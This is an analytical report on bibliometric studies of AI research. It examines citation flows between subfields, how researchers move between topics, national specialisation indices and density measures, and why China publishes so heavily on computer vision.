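The table also shows that a field's ratio for citations to itself can mislead, because a field with a larger share of the papers has a lower maximum ratio. Machine learning has the highest ratio of the three fields, at 2.26, but language papers cite their own field most often, in 82 percent of their citations. Language made up 41 percent of the papers, so its ratio could not have exceeded 2.4 even if all its citations had gone to language papers.

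Vision and language hardly cited each other. The connection may have been stronger when deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was new. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) estimates deep learning's effect with difference-in-differences, which compares the change among papers affected by a development with the change among unaffected ones. It estimates that deep learning raised citation from language to vision by 7.1 percentage points and from speech recognition to vision by 17.4 points. Computer vision was one of the first fields in which deep learning succeeded, so other fields may have cited vision papers while adopting it and had less need to once they had their own successes.

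### When a vision paper counts as machine learning

Both citation studies assign papers to fields by conference, which creates some false links between fields. Faster R-CNN, a method for finding objects in images, appeared at NeurIPS, so the five-subfield study counts it as a machine learning paper, and it is one of the five most cited in that field. Every vision paper that cites it adds to the link from vision to machine learning, so part of that link is vision researchers citing other vision researchers.

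The same thing happens in language research. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, used a language model to identify which of about 142,000 papers were about language, based on their titles and abstracts, with the name of the conference hidden. It selected 17 percent of the papers at general machine learning conferences from 2010 to 2026. About a fifth of those were false positives, but it also missed some, so the true share is probably nearer 15 percent. The language papers at these conferences include some of the most influential ones on language models, such as the paper that introduced GPT-3.

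Jurgens then followed 4,181 established language researchers. The share of their papers at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4 percent in 2015 to 31 percent in 2025. The share at language conferences held at just under 80 percent until 2020 and then fell to 63 percent. The share at AAAI and IJCAI also fell, from 19 to 7 percent. Jurgens attributes the shift more to changing habits about where to publish than to changing topics.

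Language researchers had a good reason to move to general machine learning conferences. After matching similar papers, Jurgens estimated that a language paper gets 75 to 118 percent more citations there than it would at a language conference. Both the move and the extra citations would raise the citation ratio from language to machine learning even if language researchers kept reading the same people, so not all of the increase from 0.6 to 1.1 can be counted as new exchange between the two communities.

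### Authors who change topics

The five-subfield study also measured how much individual researchers move between topics. For the 3,000 most productive authors in each field, Li, Jin and colleagues calculated the share of each author's papers on each topic in successive periods, then compared the shares using Jensen-Shannon divergence. In its usual form, this is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no topic in common. The median was between 0.25 and 0.30 in all five fields.

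This is a fairly large change, although the team interpreted it as stability. An author who went from 90 percent vision and 10 percent machine learning to 35 percent vision and 65 percent machine learning would score about 0.25, and most colleagues would say the author had changed fields.

On the other hand, errors in the data may have inflated the scores. OpenAlex sometimes merges people who have the same name. Li, Jin and colleagues mention a record for Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications. A record that combines several people will look like one author who often changes topics, and selecting the most productive authors makes such records more likely to be included. The team considers the overall effect small because very few authors in the data have implausibly high citation scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so for a sample of the most productive authors.

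Most of the 15 largest movements between topics were towards artificial intelligence, and three were away from it. The net flow into AI was 241 from computer vision and pattern recognition, 213 from computer networks and 116 from information systems. Movement between vision and AI was heavy in both directions. However, OpenAlex assigns these topics automatically, so a vision researcher who starts writing about neural networks in general may be labelled as AI without joining a new research community.

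### Methods in common

The categories that authors choose for their own papers are better evidence of what the authors think their work is about. In their deep-learning geography study, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, examined which categories appear together on some 134,000 arXiv papers in computer science and machine learning. The average paper had nearly three. The team measured how close two categories were by their cosine similarity, which for labels of this kind is:

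cosine similarity = papers in both categories ÷ √(papers in the first × papers in the second)

If two categories have 400 and 900 papers and share 120 of them, the similarity is 120 ÷ 600 = 0.2.

Klinger and colleagues found that vision, machine learning, artificial intelligence and neural networks often appeared together and formed a cluster. These were also the categories closest to deep learning. Other sensible pairs outside the cluster included logic and programming languages.

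Cosine similarity partly adjusts for category size, but it does not compare the overlap with what chance would produce. Two unrelated categories that each covered half of all papers would score 0.5, while two that each covered 1 percent would score 0.01. Vision and machine learning are among the biggest categories on arXiv, so they would appear fairly close even if they were unrelated. arXiv also has two machine learning categories, one under computer science and one under statistics, which unsurprisingly often occur together.

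The spread of deep learning is stronger evidence of shared methods. Klinger and colleagues found that it accounted for 3 percent of the papers before 2012 and 15 percent afterwards, and that its share rose in virtually every area of computer science. But researchers in different fields can adopt the same method without paying much attention to each other's work. When Li, Jin and colleagues plotted papers by the similarity of their text, the areas for vision and language were separate at first but had joined by 2020 to 2024. Yet Muntakim and colleagues found almost no citations between the two fields in nearly the same years. The areas may have joined because the fields share vocabulary and methods, or because the number of papers grew, which fills up any plot of this kind.

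Methods can also spread without much collaboration. Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem*, studied 1,090,138 papers from 1970 to 2017 that used AI terms, nearly half of them outside computer science, mathematics and statistics. They compared the number of collaborations between groups of authors with the number expected from the groups' sizes. Researchers who published only in those three disciplines worked mostly with one another or with engineers, and rarely with the biologists and other specialists who applied their methods. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, found that social scientists and others likewise did not cite AI in proportion to its growing output.

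### Robotics, data mining and the 2013 claim

The five fields in the study by Li, Jin and colleagues do not include robotics or data mining, and Muntakim and colleagues leave them out too. The evidence on how robotics and data mining interact with other fields is thinner and mostly indirect.

Gargiulo and colleagues included both in their map of AI. Like the 2013 team, they linked terms that appeared in the same papers, starting with 594 terms from online glossaries. Unlike the 2013 team, they then filtered out the many weak links, keeping only those that were unusually strong for the terms they joined. This reduced the number of links from 24,358 to 3,276. The remaining network divided into 15 specialities, including robotics, data mining, computer vision and face recognition.

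Vision had connections to deep learning and to classifiers, the programs at the core of pattern recognition. Gargiulo and colleagues highlight no such connections for robotics or data mining. A field that forms a separate speciality can still be connected to others, because the grouping program puts each term in exactly one group.

Two findings suggest close contact between robotics and other fields. Gargiulo and colleagues found that AI terms were much more common in robotics journals than in the average discipline, and Dunham and colleagues found that cross-posts from other categories make up a larger share of robotics papers than of vision papers on arXiv. For data mining, *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* concludes from citations at leading AI conferences that data mining researchers drew on many fields. None of these findings shows how strong the links are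 compared with chance. An observed-to-expected ratio for papers at the robotics conference ICRA and the data mining conference KDD would be a better test.

The 2013 claim that data mining, vision and pattern recognition interact strongly is most convincing for vision and pattern recognition. They are so close that arXiv and OpenAlex each put them in a single category, which also makes it impossible to measure citations between them. The claim looks doubtful for data mining and vision. In the five-subfield study, vision cited every other field except machine learning less than chance would predict, including web and retrieval, the nearest substitute for data mining. Data mining and vision do share methods, but both could have taken them from machine learning.

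The institutional maps may also have made robotics look more isolated than it is. Its leading institutions in 2013 differed from those in the other fields, but many robotics papers are also vision or machine learning papers. A roboticist at a university without a strong vision group can still download a vision model and cite the paper that describes it.

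## Why countries specialise in different subfields

Countries concentrate on different parts of AI, even though researchers anywhere can download the same vision model. The specialisation index is a country's share of the world's papers in a subfield divided by its share of all AI papers. A country with 3 percent of the world's AI papers and 6 percent of the world's robotics papers therefore has an index of 2 in robotics. National shares of all AI papers, the baseline for this index, have changed a great deal since 2000.

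### National shares of all AI papers

The table shows each country's percentage of the world's AI papers, based on Hung's fractional counts. The European Union (EU) figure includes Germany and France but not the United Kingdom.

| | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9 | 28.7 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 35.9 |
| United States | 27.6 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| European Union | 29.5 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 12.4 |
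| India | 1.1 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Japan | 8.9 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| United Kingdom | 8.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Germany | 6.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| France | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

China's share first peaked in 2009, fell until 2016 and has more than doubled since. IEEE conferences were accepting many poor papers from China at about the time of the 2009 peak, which may partly explain it. The world total grew so quickly that China's share could fall even if its output did not.

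These percentages are based on incomplete data. OpenAlex has affiliations for only about 51 percent of AI papers, and the 2025 figures are provisional. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), attributes only 17.8 percent of 2024 papers to China and 7.3 percent to the United States, but it puts 39.3 percent in an "unknown" category. Excluding the unknown papers raises China's share to 29 percent and the United States' to 12 percent, fairly close to Hung's results.

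A different definition of AI can reverse the order of countries. *Research on Artificial Intelligence*, by Digital Science, a company that sells research data, counted papers in fields ranging from machine learning to computational mathematics. It gave the United States 30 percent of the world total for 2014 to 2023 and China 18 percent. For measuring specialisation, taking the subfield figures and the total from the same collection of papers matters more than which total is right.

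### A map of AI based on its authors

The most detailed evidence on national specialities comes from *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026). The team, from universities in Hong Kong and Nanjing, took papers from 41 AI conferences and 139 AI journals. They removed workshop papers, papers from before 1990 and those without an abstract or author data, which left 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021, about half of them from conferences.

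Zhou and colleagues used a topic model to find topics in the titles and abstracts of papers, rather than using ready-made subfields. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers, then describes each paper as a mixture of topics, such as 60 percent object recognition and 40 percent mobile robots. The analyst has to choose the number of topics. Zhou and colleagues tried seven values between 50 and 500 and chose 150, which balanced how often each topic's main words occur together against how distinctive those words are. They then named each topic by hand. Their main results also held with 100 and 200 topics.

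Some of the 150, such as "experimental result", "literature review" and "efficient implementation", are not topics in the ordinary sense. A country could appear to specialise in one of these just because of how its researchers write their abstracts.

The next step was to measure relatedness, meaning how close two topics are. Zhou and colleagues gave each topic a list with one number per author, the amount of work that author had done on the topic. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, in the form that suits amounts instead of labels:

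relatedness = sum over all authors of (work on the first topic × work on the second) ÷ (length of the first list × length of the second)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose three authors have written 3, 4 and 0 papers on object recognition and 0, 4 and 3 on mobile robots. Both lists have a length of 5. Only the second author has written on both topics, so the sum of the products is 4 × 4 = 16, and the relatedness is 16 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.64. With no authors in common it would be 0, and with identical lists it would be 1.

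Fields are linked by shared authors rather than citations because researchers often cite work they could not have done themselves. *The Research Space* (Guevara, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) maps all the sciences this way, using the Google Scholar profiles of 319,049 researchers. It found almost no correlation between how likely two fields were to share authors and how strongly a citation-based map connected them. For example, crustacean research and marine biology shared many authors but had few links in the citation map.

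In AI, the median relatedness between pairs of topics was 0.31. To check that this reflected real habits, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the author lists among the papers 1,000 times and recalculated it. The shuffled data gave higher values because random assignment spreads each author across many topics, which makes the topics' author lists more alike. Real authors stick to a few topics, so most pairs of topics have less in common.

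The test shows that AI researchers specialise, but not which pairs of topics are unusually close. The team could have identified those pairs by dividing each pair's relatedness by its value in the shuffled data, much as citation analysts divide observed citations by expected ones. Part of the relatedness also comes from single papers that cover two topics, since an author whose only paper is on robot vision still links robotics with vision.

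A clustering program then sorted the topics into six groups.

| Cluster | Number of topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core algorithms and tasks | 35 | classification, feature extraction, the language model BERT |
| Computer vision | 16 | image processing, object recognition, fingerprints |
| Mathematical models, with some language topics | 49 | support vector machines, data mining, sentiment analysis |
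| Robotics | 8 | mobile robots, robot arms, autonomous vehicles |
| Downstream tasks | 12 | machine translation, semantic parsing, dialogue systems |
| Classic algorithms | 30 | fuzzy logic, evolutionary algorithms, expert systems |

The core topics were close to most others and sat in the middle of the map, while translation and similar tasks were at the edge. Surprisingly, robot hands and two-legged robots are in the same cluster as machine translation, and a method that robots use to map their surroundings is among the mathematical models. The clusters are useful for describing a country's profile in broad terms, but not for defining the subfields.

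### Six national profiles

Zhou and colleagues calculated the specialisation index of every topic for the six countries with the most papers, which together produced 60 percent of the total.

- **The United States** specialised in a wide range of topics, especially in language and robotics.
- **China** had two areas of strength. One was computer vision, including image processing and object recognition, and the other was classical statistical methods such as clustering and support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes.
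- **Japan** specialised narrowly, in robotics and manufacturing.
- **Germany** was strongest in language.
- **France** stood out mainly in mathematical topics.
- **The United Kingdom** had only scattered specialities, in language and classic algorithms.

No country can specialise in every topic, even one with a profile as broad as that of the United States. A country's specialisation index, weighted by topic size, always averages exactly 1, so topics above 1 must be offset by others below it. The study presents the profiles as maps without the index values, so it is hard to tell whether Japan devoted twice or five times the average share of its papers to robotics.

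The profiles also combine three decades. China was already specialised in vision in the 2000s, while the United States became specialised in language only in the 2010s. A country's specialisation can change even if its researchers keep doing the same work. *Some New Views on Product Space and Related Diversification* (Nomaler and Verspagen, 2022) points out that, for exports, a country's index can fall below 1 because of what other countries do.

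China's growth could easily have had this effect. Suppose that vision makes up 30 percent of China's papers, 20 percent of everyone else's on average, and 22 percent of one particular country's. When China produces 5 percent of the world's papers, vision makes up 20.5 percent of the world total and that country's index is 1.07. When China produces 36 percent, vision makes up 23.6 percent of the total and the index drops to 0.93, so the country no longer counts as specialised in vision even though its own share is still 22 percent. In the same way, other countries' indices rise in subfields that Chinese researchers favour less, which may account for some of the American gain in language.

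*Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) gives a different picture of China from the research-space study, but a less convincing one. It compared papers by Chinese, EU and American researchers in 17 leading AI journals. China had 35 percent of the 418 vision papers, but 65 percent of the 107 papers in a category that combined robotics, planning and multi-agent systems, which makes vision look like one of its weaker areas. None of the 17 journals specialises in robotics, and the comparison leaves out the major vision conferences, whereas the research-space study covers both journals and conferences.

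*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that in research on large language models, the United States put more emphasis on applications and prompting, and China on models that combine vision with language. This fits China's profile, since a country with many vision researchers could be expected to enter language-model research through vision.

### Density and the move into new topics

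The idea that countries move into topics near those they already know is a form of path dependence, in which earlier choices limit or steer later ones. To test it, Zhou and colleagues used density, a measure from research on exports. It is the portion of a topic's total relatedness that lies with topics in which the country is already specialised:

density = total relatedness to the topics in which the country is specialised ÷ total relatedness to all other topics

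Suppose there are only three topics besides robot grasping, and its relatedness is 0.6 to motion planning, 0.3 to object recognition and 0.1 to machine translation, for a total of 1. A country specialised in motion planning and translation has a density of 0.7 in robot grasping, while one specialised in object recognition and translation has a density of 0.4. Both countries have two specialities, but the first should find it easier to move into grasping because more of the people who work on grasping also work on that country's specialities.

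*The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (2007), the original work on exports, found that for 79 percent of products, density was higher in the countries that went on to specialise in them than in those that did not. Zhou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in AI. They divided the data into the 1990s, the 2000s and 2010 to 2021, and took the topics in which a country's index was not above 1 in one period. Topics whose index rose above 1 in the next period had much higher densities than those whose index did not. A country was also more likely to gain a topic that was very close to at least one of its existing specialities.

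The evidence is weaker than it seems, partly because the map is static: Zhou and colleagues calculated relatedness from the whole period, including the years they were trying to explain. If many researchers moved from image processing to object detection in the 2010s, their moves would have brought those two topics closer together on the map, which would then appear to predict the moves.

A more serious problem is that density depends heavily on how many specialities a country has. In *Related or Unrelated Diversification*, Nomaler and Verspagen (2023) studied the exports of 155 countries in 1,224 product groups. The number of products in which a country specialised alone explained 92 percent of the variation in density. Adding the number of countries that specialised in each product raised this to 93 percent. Neither count measures whether the products have anything in common.

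The same is likely to happen with AI topics. A country specialised in 75 of the 150 topics will have a density of around 0.5 almost everywhere on the map, and one specialised in 30 will have a density of around 0.2. If countries with many specialities are also better at entering any new topic, perhaps because they have more money and more universities, new specialities will have high densities even if closeness is irrelevant. In the export data, countries with more specialities were more likely to gain new ones. But when Nomaler and Verspagen separated the part of density that reflects relatedness from the part that does not, both parts helped to predict gains and losses. Relatedness had a strong influence only in countries that were already diversified.

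The earlier map of all the sciences avoided both problems. Guevara and colleagues built it from papers published up to 2010 and used it to predict changes from 2011 on. They ranked the fields separately for each country, so a country's breadth could not improve the score. They measured accuracy as the chance that the map ranked a field the country entered above one it did not enter, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 77 countries, the average score was 0.68 for predicting which fields a country would publish in for the first time and about 0.64 for predicting which it would become specialised in. For individual researchers, the score was 0.90.

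This is probably the best estimate of how strong path dependence is for countries. The effect is real but modest, and much weaker than for individual researchers, because a country can hire people who already know a new field, while a researcher has to learn it.

### Are papers in a country's strong areas cited more?

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether a paper does better if its topics are close to its country's strengths. They gave each paper a score, the "adjacent development level", by averaging the country's densities in the paper's topics. A paper split evenly between topics with densities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.5. For papers with authors from several countries, they averaged the countries' scores. They counted a paper as high-impact if its citations over five years were in the top 5 percent for its publication year.

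In the raw data, papers that scored about 0.6 were four times as likely to be high-impact as papers that scored about 0.1. The team then fitted a logistic regression to 279,475 papers to estimate how the score changes the odds of high impact, holding constant the number of authors, international collaboration, co-authors at companies, the year and the subfield. The coefficient on the score was 5.074 (standard error 0.128), too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

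In the model, an increase of 0.1 in the score multiplies the odds of high impact by 1.66 (e to the power of 0.5074). An increase from 0.1 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by nearly 13, compared with a fourfold difference in the raw data. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on the model.

Even so, the score explains little about which papers become highly cited. Adding it raised the pseudo R², a rough measure of how much of the variation a model explains, by about half, but only from 0.031 to 0.046. The full model still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

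The score may also partly reflect which country a paper comes from. The regression table lists effects for year and field but none for country. A country active in many topics has a high density in almost all of them, so nearly all of its papers get high scores. American papers might be cited more because of rich universities, famous authors or a large home audience, and the regression would count some of that advantage as an effect of closeness between topics. The coefficient on international collaboration fell from 0.387 to 0.214 when the team added the score, which is one sign of this problem. Part of the apparent benefit of international collaboration was presumably the benefit of working with researchers from certain countries.

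The best reply to this objection is in the study's supplement, which examines the six countries separately. The score had a strong effect within every country except the United Kingdom, and a country's general strength cannot explain differences among its own papers. But some topics attract more citations than others wherever the work is done. Vision topics were more likely to produce high-impact papers, so China's vision papers would do well even if specialisation brought no advantage. The controls for broad subfields may remove only part of this effect. Japan's result is harder to explain this way because many robotics topics were less likely to produce high-impact papers, so it is some of the better evidence that specialisation itself helps.

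Papers in a country's strong areas are not necessarily better. Researchers tend to know and cite the work of people nearby, and a Japanese roboticist has many colleagues at home who might cite a robotics paper. Excluding citations from the same country in a country-by-country model would separate the quality of the work from the size of the home audience.

### Industry, policy, data and language

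Some national specialities in AI may come from a country's broader technological strengths. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI patents with all patents from the United States, Japan, South Korea and China between 1974 and 2018. When a country specialised in a technology within AI, it usually specialised in that technology in general too. AI specialities without such a base were rare and seldom lasted. China, for instance, quickly lost its early AI specialities in medical diagnosis and speech. The only exception was South Korea's AI speciality in speech, which lasted.

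This could explain Japan's profile better than anything in the AI research space. According to *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026), Japan had the largest share of the world's patents on traditional robots in the 1980s, before most of the papers in the research-space study appeared. Japanese researchers could draw on a large industry and on engineers trained in control and mechanics. Density doesn't account for either because it only includes AI topics. Patents measure commercial invention, and the study by Leusin and colleagues does not establish causes, but the order of events makes the explanation plausible. The case of California suggests that nearby companies may also matter within countries.

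Public funding and policy are popular explanations for China's rise. Hung cites work that attributes it to centralised investment, and other work that blames Europe's decline on fragmented research systems, but tests neither claim. Both claims concern how much AI research a country produces, not how that research is divided among subfields. Funding spread equally across AI raises a country's world share but does not change its specialisation index. Funding or policy could explain China's strength in vision only if the government had favoured vision over other subfields. China already specialised in vision in the 2000s, so the national AI plan of 2017 cannot have created that speciality, although earlier research programmes might have.

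The study of language-model papers suggests a related cause, "unique national interests" in particular applications, such as robotics in the United States and translation and medicine in the United Kingdom. This is only a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because the main evidence for a country's interests is often the research that those interests are supposed to explain.

Language and access to data are the least tested explanations. English-speaking countries might lead in language research because so much of the available text is in English, while countries where English is less common might favour vision because photographs need no translation. The American and Chinese profiles fit this explanation, but the German and British ones do not, since Germany specialised in language more clearly than the United Kingdom did. A country surrounded by speakers of other languages may have more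 reason to work on translation. Access to data could also matter, for example if hospitals or camera operators in one country share images more freely, but none of these studies measures it.

Because robotics equipment is expensive, a country that has already paid for robotics laboratories has a reason to keep using them, and a country without them may choose a cheaper subfield. This would probably make robotics specialities more stable than those in data mining or language processing.

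Density cannot separate these explanations. If a ministry funds the same group of related topics for thirty years, the country will enter new topics close to its old ones, just as it would if skills were the cause. Li and Neffke (2022), in *Evaluating the principle of relatedness*, found a similar ambiguity in American cities' industries. Relatedness helped to predict the size of industries even in the public sector and local services, where access to local skills is not the main reason for their location. Of the many versions of the method they tried, 10 to 20 percent did no better than random relatedness. The method was also much better at predicting where industries were than where they would grow, so a government that used the AI map to choose its next speciality would be relying on the weaker kind of prediction.

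## Computer vision and pattern recognition

Nearly a third of all AI papers are on computer vision, about twice as many as on robotics. China publishes far more computer vision papers than any other country. It comes first on every recent count, though the size of its lead depends on whether analysts count all papers, highly cited papers or authors at the main conference.

### Where vision research is done

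The newest national figures come from ETO's Research Almanac, which covers English-language vision papers from 2019 to 2024. China accounts for 35 percent of the world total, India 13 percent and the United States 11 percent. In the table, highly cited papers are the top 10 percent of each year's papers by citations. The last two columns are calculated from ETO's counts.

| Country | Vision papers | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Highly cited vision papers | Highly cited share of its vision papers | Vision's share of its AI papers |
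|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 201,008 | 101% | 25,365 | 13% | 44% |
| India | 72,292 | 164% | 3,658 | 5% | 39% |
| United States | 62,601 | 25% | 11,242 | 18% | 24% |
| United Kingdom | 20,359 | 37% | 3,987 | 20% | 26% |
| South Korea | 17,149 | 74% | 2,440 | 14% | 36% |
| Germany | 17,131 | 46% | 2,646 | 15% | 26% |

China has the most vision papers and the most highly cited ones. It has 3.2 times as many vision papers as the United States, but only 2.3 times as many highly cited ones. American vision papers average 45.6 citations and Chinese ones 25.2, so China has only about 1.8 times as many citations in total. India drops from second place among all vision papers to fourth among highly cited ones.

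A few years ago, the leading country depended on the measure. *Total Number of 10% Top-Cited Scientific Publications in Computer Vision*, from a statistics site, put the United States ahead of China in 2019, by 256 highly cited papers to 194. A companion page, *China*, ranked China first that year for all papers, with about 2,400. These figures must come from a much smaller database than CSET's, which has an average of 33,500 Chinese vision papers a year.

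ETO's *The state of global AI research* found a similar split for AI as a whole in 2017 to 2022. China published the most papers, but the United States had 36 percent of the highly cited ones and China 31 percent. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, China leads by 33 percent to 24 percent. ETO has improved its information on authors' affiliations since the earlier analysis, and better data must explain much of this change because the two periods have four years in common. Without the better data, the American share would have had to be 36 points lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2017 and 2018, assuming the same number of papers every year. The difference between the two editions is therefore not reliable evidence of a trend.

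Most of China's lead in AI output is in vision. In the newest figures, China has about 198,000 more AI papers than the United States, and vision accounts for 138,000 of that difference, or 70 percent. Vision makes up about 31 percent of AI papers worldwide. Measured against that share, China has a specialisation index of 1.4 and the United States one of 0.8. But in the three largest producers, vision has grown more slowly than AI as a whole. One likely reason is the boom in large language models, on which researchers published more than 130,000 papers in the same six years, according to ETO.

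The ten institutions with the most vision papers are all Chinese. The Chinese Academy of Sciences comes first with 12,646, followed by the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhejiang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua. Nine of the top ten institutions for highly cited vision papers are also Chinese, and the other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Stanford, MIT and Harvard are in the top ten for highly cited papers in AI as a whole, but not in vision. Vision research is concentrated in China but spread over many institutions there, and even the Chinese Academy of Sciences has only about 2 percent of the world's vision papers.

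Author counts at CVPR, the leading vision conference, show a similar pattern. The *CVPR 2024 Venue Overview* from Paper Copilot, an unofficial site that compiles conference data, lists 7,145 authors in China and 3,271 in the United States. The *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview* lists 8,192 and 2,966, so China went from having 2.2 times as many authors as the United States to 2.8 times as many. India is not among the top eight countries in either year, even though it publishes more vision papers than the United States. It must have had fewer than 234 authors in 2025, the number for eighth-placed Canada.

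Counting authors favours countries with large research teams. The Chinese totals probably include Hong Kong, which has no separate entry even though the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology alone had 198 authors in 2025.

For 2026, Huang (2026), in *Guangdong Takes Center Stage at CVPR*, reports 23,233 authors in China and 7,556 in the United States. These counts come from submissions, so they include people whose papers the conference rejected. That explains how the Chinese count could nearly triple in a year when accepted papers rose only from 2,878 to the 4,089 that CVPR (2026) announced. The Chinese count is 3.1 times the American one, which may continue the trend, or Chinese authors may make up a larger share of submissions than of accepted papers.

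### What the monopoly-risk rating rests on

In December 2025, The Strategist reported that ASPI rated vision at high risk of Chinese monopoly, based on highly cited papers from 2020 to 2024. The article gave no percentages for vision, but ASPI's high rating requires at least a threefold lead and eight of the top ten institutions.

The Almanac's data easily meet the condition on institutions. Even if the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university were counted as one institution, at least eight of the top ten would still be Chinese. But the lead in the Almanac's data is 2.3 times, which falls short of three.

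Much of the difference probably comes from joint papers, which CSET counts in full for each country and ASPI divides among the countries involved. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) counted one group of vision papers both ways. Dividing the joint papers reduced China's total by 11 percent, from 6,293 to 5,600, and the American total by 30 percent, from 1,894 to 1,326. Applying the same reductions to the Almanac's highly cited papers would give China about 22,600 and the United States about 7,900, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. ASPI's different database and search terms could account for the rest of the difference.

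The rating therefore rests on a large lead in published research, though that lead is close to the threshold in CSET's data. "Monopoly" is a strong word for it, since anyone can read a published vision paper and use the method. ASPI intends the rating as an early sign of which country may dominate a technology later, and it does not measure products, patents or unpublished company research.

A high rating is also no longer unusual. According to The Strategist, the number of AI technologies rated high doubled to four in the 2026 update, when machine learning and advanced data analytics received that rating. China's rating in vision partly reflects its growth in almost every technology that ASPI tracks.

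### What became of pattern recognition

For decades, most programs that recognised things in images worked in two steps. The first turned the image into features, such as the edges of an object or the strokes of a letter, and the second used a classifier to decide from those features what the image showed. Computer vision supplied many of the features, and pattern recognition supplied the classifiers, which worked just as well on sounds or heartbeats. Both steps were still prominent in the IEEE records that Li and colleagues studied, where "feature extraction" was the second most common keyword of 2009 to 2013 and "support vector machines", a type of classifier, was the third.

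Deep learning combined the two steps. A convolutional neural network, the type most used for images in the 2010s, learns the features and the classification together from labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues found that papers on such networks increased rapidly from about 2012. A simpler kind of neural network, the multilayer perceptron, had been the largest topic in AI in the early 1990s but gradually became less prominent.

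Once a single network did both jobs, there was less reason to separate the two fields. CVPR still has "pattern recognition" in its full name, but its organizers describe it as "the premier annual computer vision event". arXiv and OpenAlex each use one category for both fields, although Microsoft Academic Graph, the database used in the research-space study, kept them separate.

Only the pattern recognition work on images became part of computer vision, while much of the rest became ordinary machine learning. In the research-space study, the vision cluster includes fingerprints and optical character recognition (reading printed or handwritten text from images), but not support vector machines or speech recognition.

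The change in categories can distort comparisons over time. Suppose one country has 100 papers on vision and 120 on pattern recognition, while another has 120 on vision and 100 on pattern recognition. If a database merges the categories, both countries have 220 "vision" papers. The first country's vision count rises by 120 percent and the second's by 83 percent, without any new papers. Li and colleagues found more pattern recognition than vision in China and the reverse in the United States, so a series that starts with their narrow definition of vision and continues with arXiv's broad one would exaggerate China's rise.

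### Two accounts of China's vision research

The research-space study found that China already specialised in vision in the 2000s. But the 2013 IEEE study, whose papers mostly date from around 2010, ranked vision last of three fields in China, behind data mining and pattern recognition, and first in the United States.

Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared the amount of work in three fields within each country, while Zhou and colleagues compared each country's share of work on a topic with the world's share. The table illustrates this with invented paper counts.

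| | Data mining | Pattern recognition | Vision | Other AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 40 | 32 | 28 | 50 | 150 |
| United States | 26 | 33 | 41 | 200 | 300 |

Vision is the smallest of the three fields in China and the largest in the United States, as in the 2013 study. But it makes up a larger share of all AI papers in China (19 percent) than in the United States (14 percent). Calculated from these two countries alone, China's specialisation index in vision would be 1.2.

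Vision is the smallest of the three fields in China and the largest in the United States, so it makes up at most a third of the three fields' combined total in China and at least a third in the United States. It can be a larger share of all AI in China only because the three fields together make up a larger part of AI there.

The research-space study suggests that this condition held. Besides vision, China specialised in clustering and support vector machines, which are standard tools of data mining and pattern recognition. The United States was strongest in language and robotics, which belong under "other AI" in the table. On this reading, both studies found a country that strongly emphasised computer vision, data mining and pattern recognition.

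Different field boundaries probably also contributed. Li and colleagues put handwriting recognition under pattern recognition, while Zhou and colleagues put optical character recognition under vision. If all 32 of China's invented pattern recognition papers moved to vision, vision would have 60 papers and become the largest field. Only some would actually move, but even then vision might no longer come last.

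The effect of the choice of papers is harder to assess. The 2013 study's search terms favoured data mining in every country, so they alone cannot explain why the order differed. The mix of conferences that IEEE published, which did not include KDD, may have contributed.

The research-space study does not establish whether China really published more on data mining than on vision. Zhou and colleagues took their conferences from the AI section of a China Computer Federation list, which excluded KDD because the list puts it in a separate section on databases and data mining. Neither study published the national totals needed to show how much each difference affects the results.

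Later evidence supports the finding that China specialises in vision. Acharya and colleagues found that vision made up 39 percent of Chinese AI research in 2019, compared with 30 percent worldwide, an index of 1.3. The Almanac's figures, which use a newer collection of papers and a different counting rule, give an index of 1.4.

### Why China publishes so much on vision

Demand for surveillance is the explanation that can be tested with the most evidence. Acharya and colleagues used software to identify the research tasks named in papers' titles or abstracts, and looked for six that are useful for surveillance: recognising faces, following a person from one camera to another (person re-identification), recognising actions, reading emotions, counting crowds and detecting attempts to fool face recognition. Of roughly 260,000 vision papers from 2015 to 2019, about 14,000, or 5.5 percent, concerned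 at least one of these tasks.

The proportion of surveillance papers was 6 percent in China. In 2019 it was 4 percent in the United States and the European Union, and between 7 and 8 percent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Surveillance papers are too few to explain China's emphasis on vision. Without them, vision would still make up about 37.5 percent of Chinese AI research and about 29 percent worldwide, so the gap would remain close to 9 percentage points.

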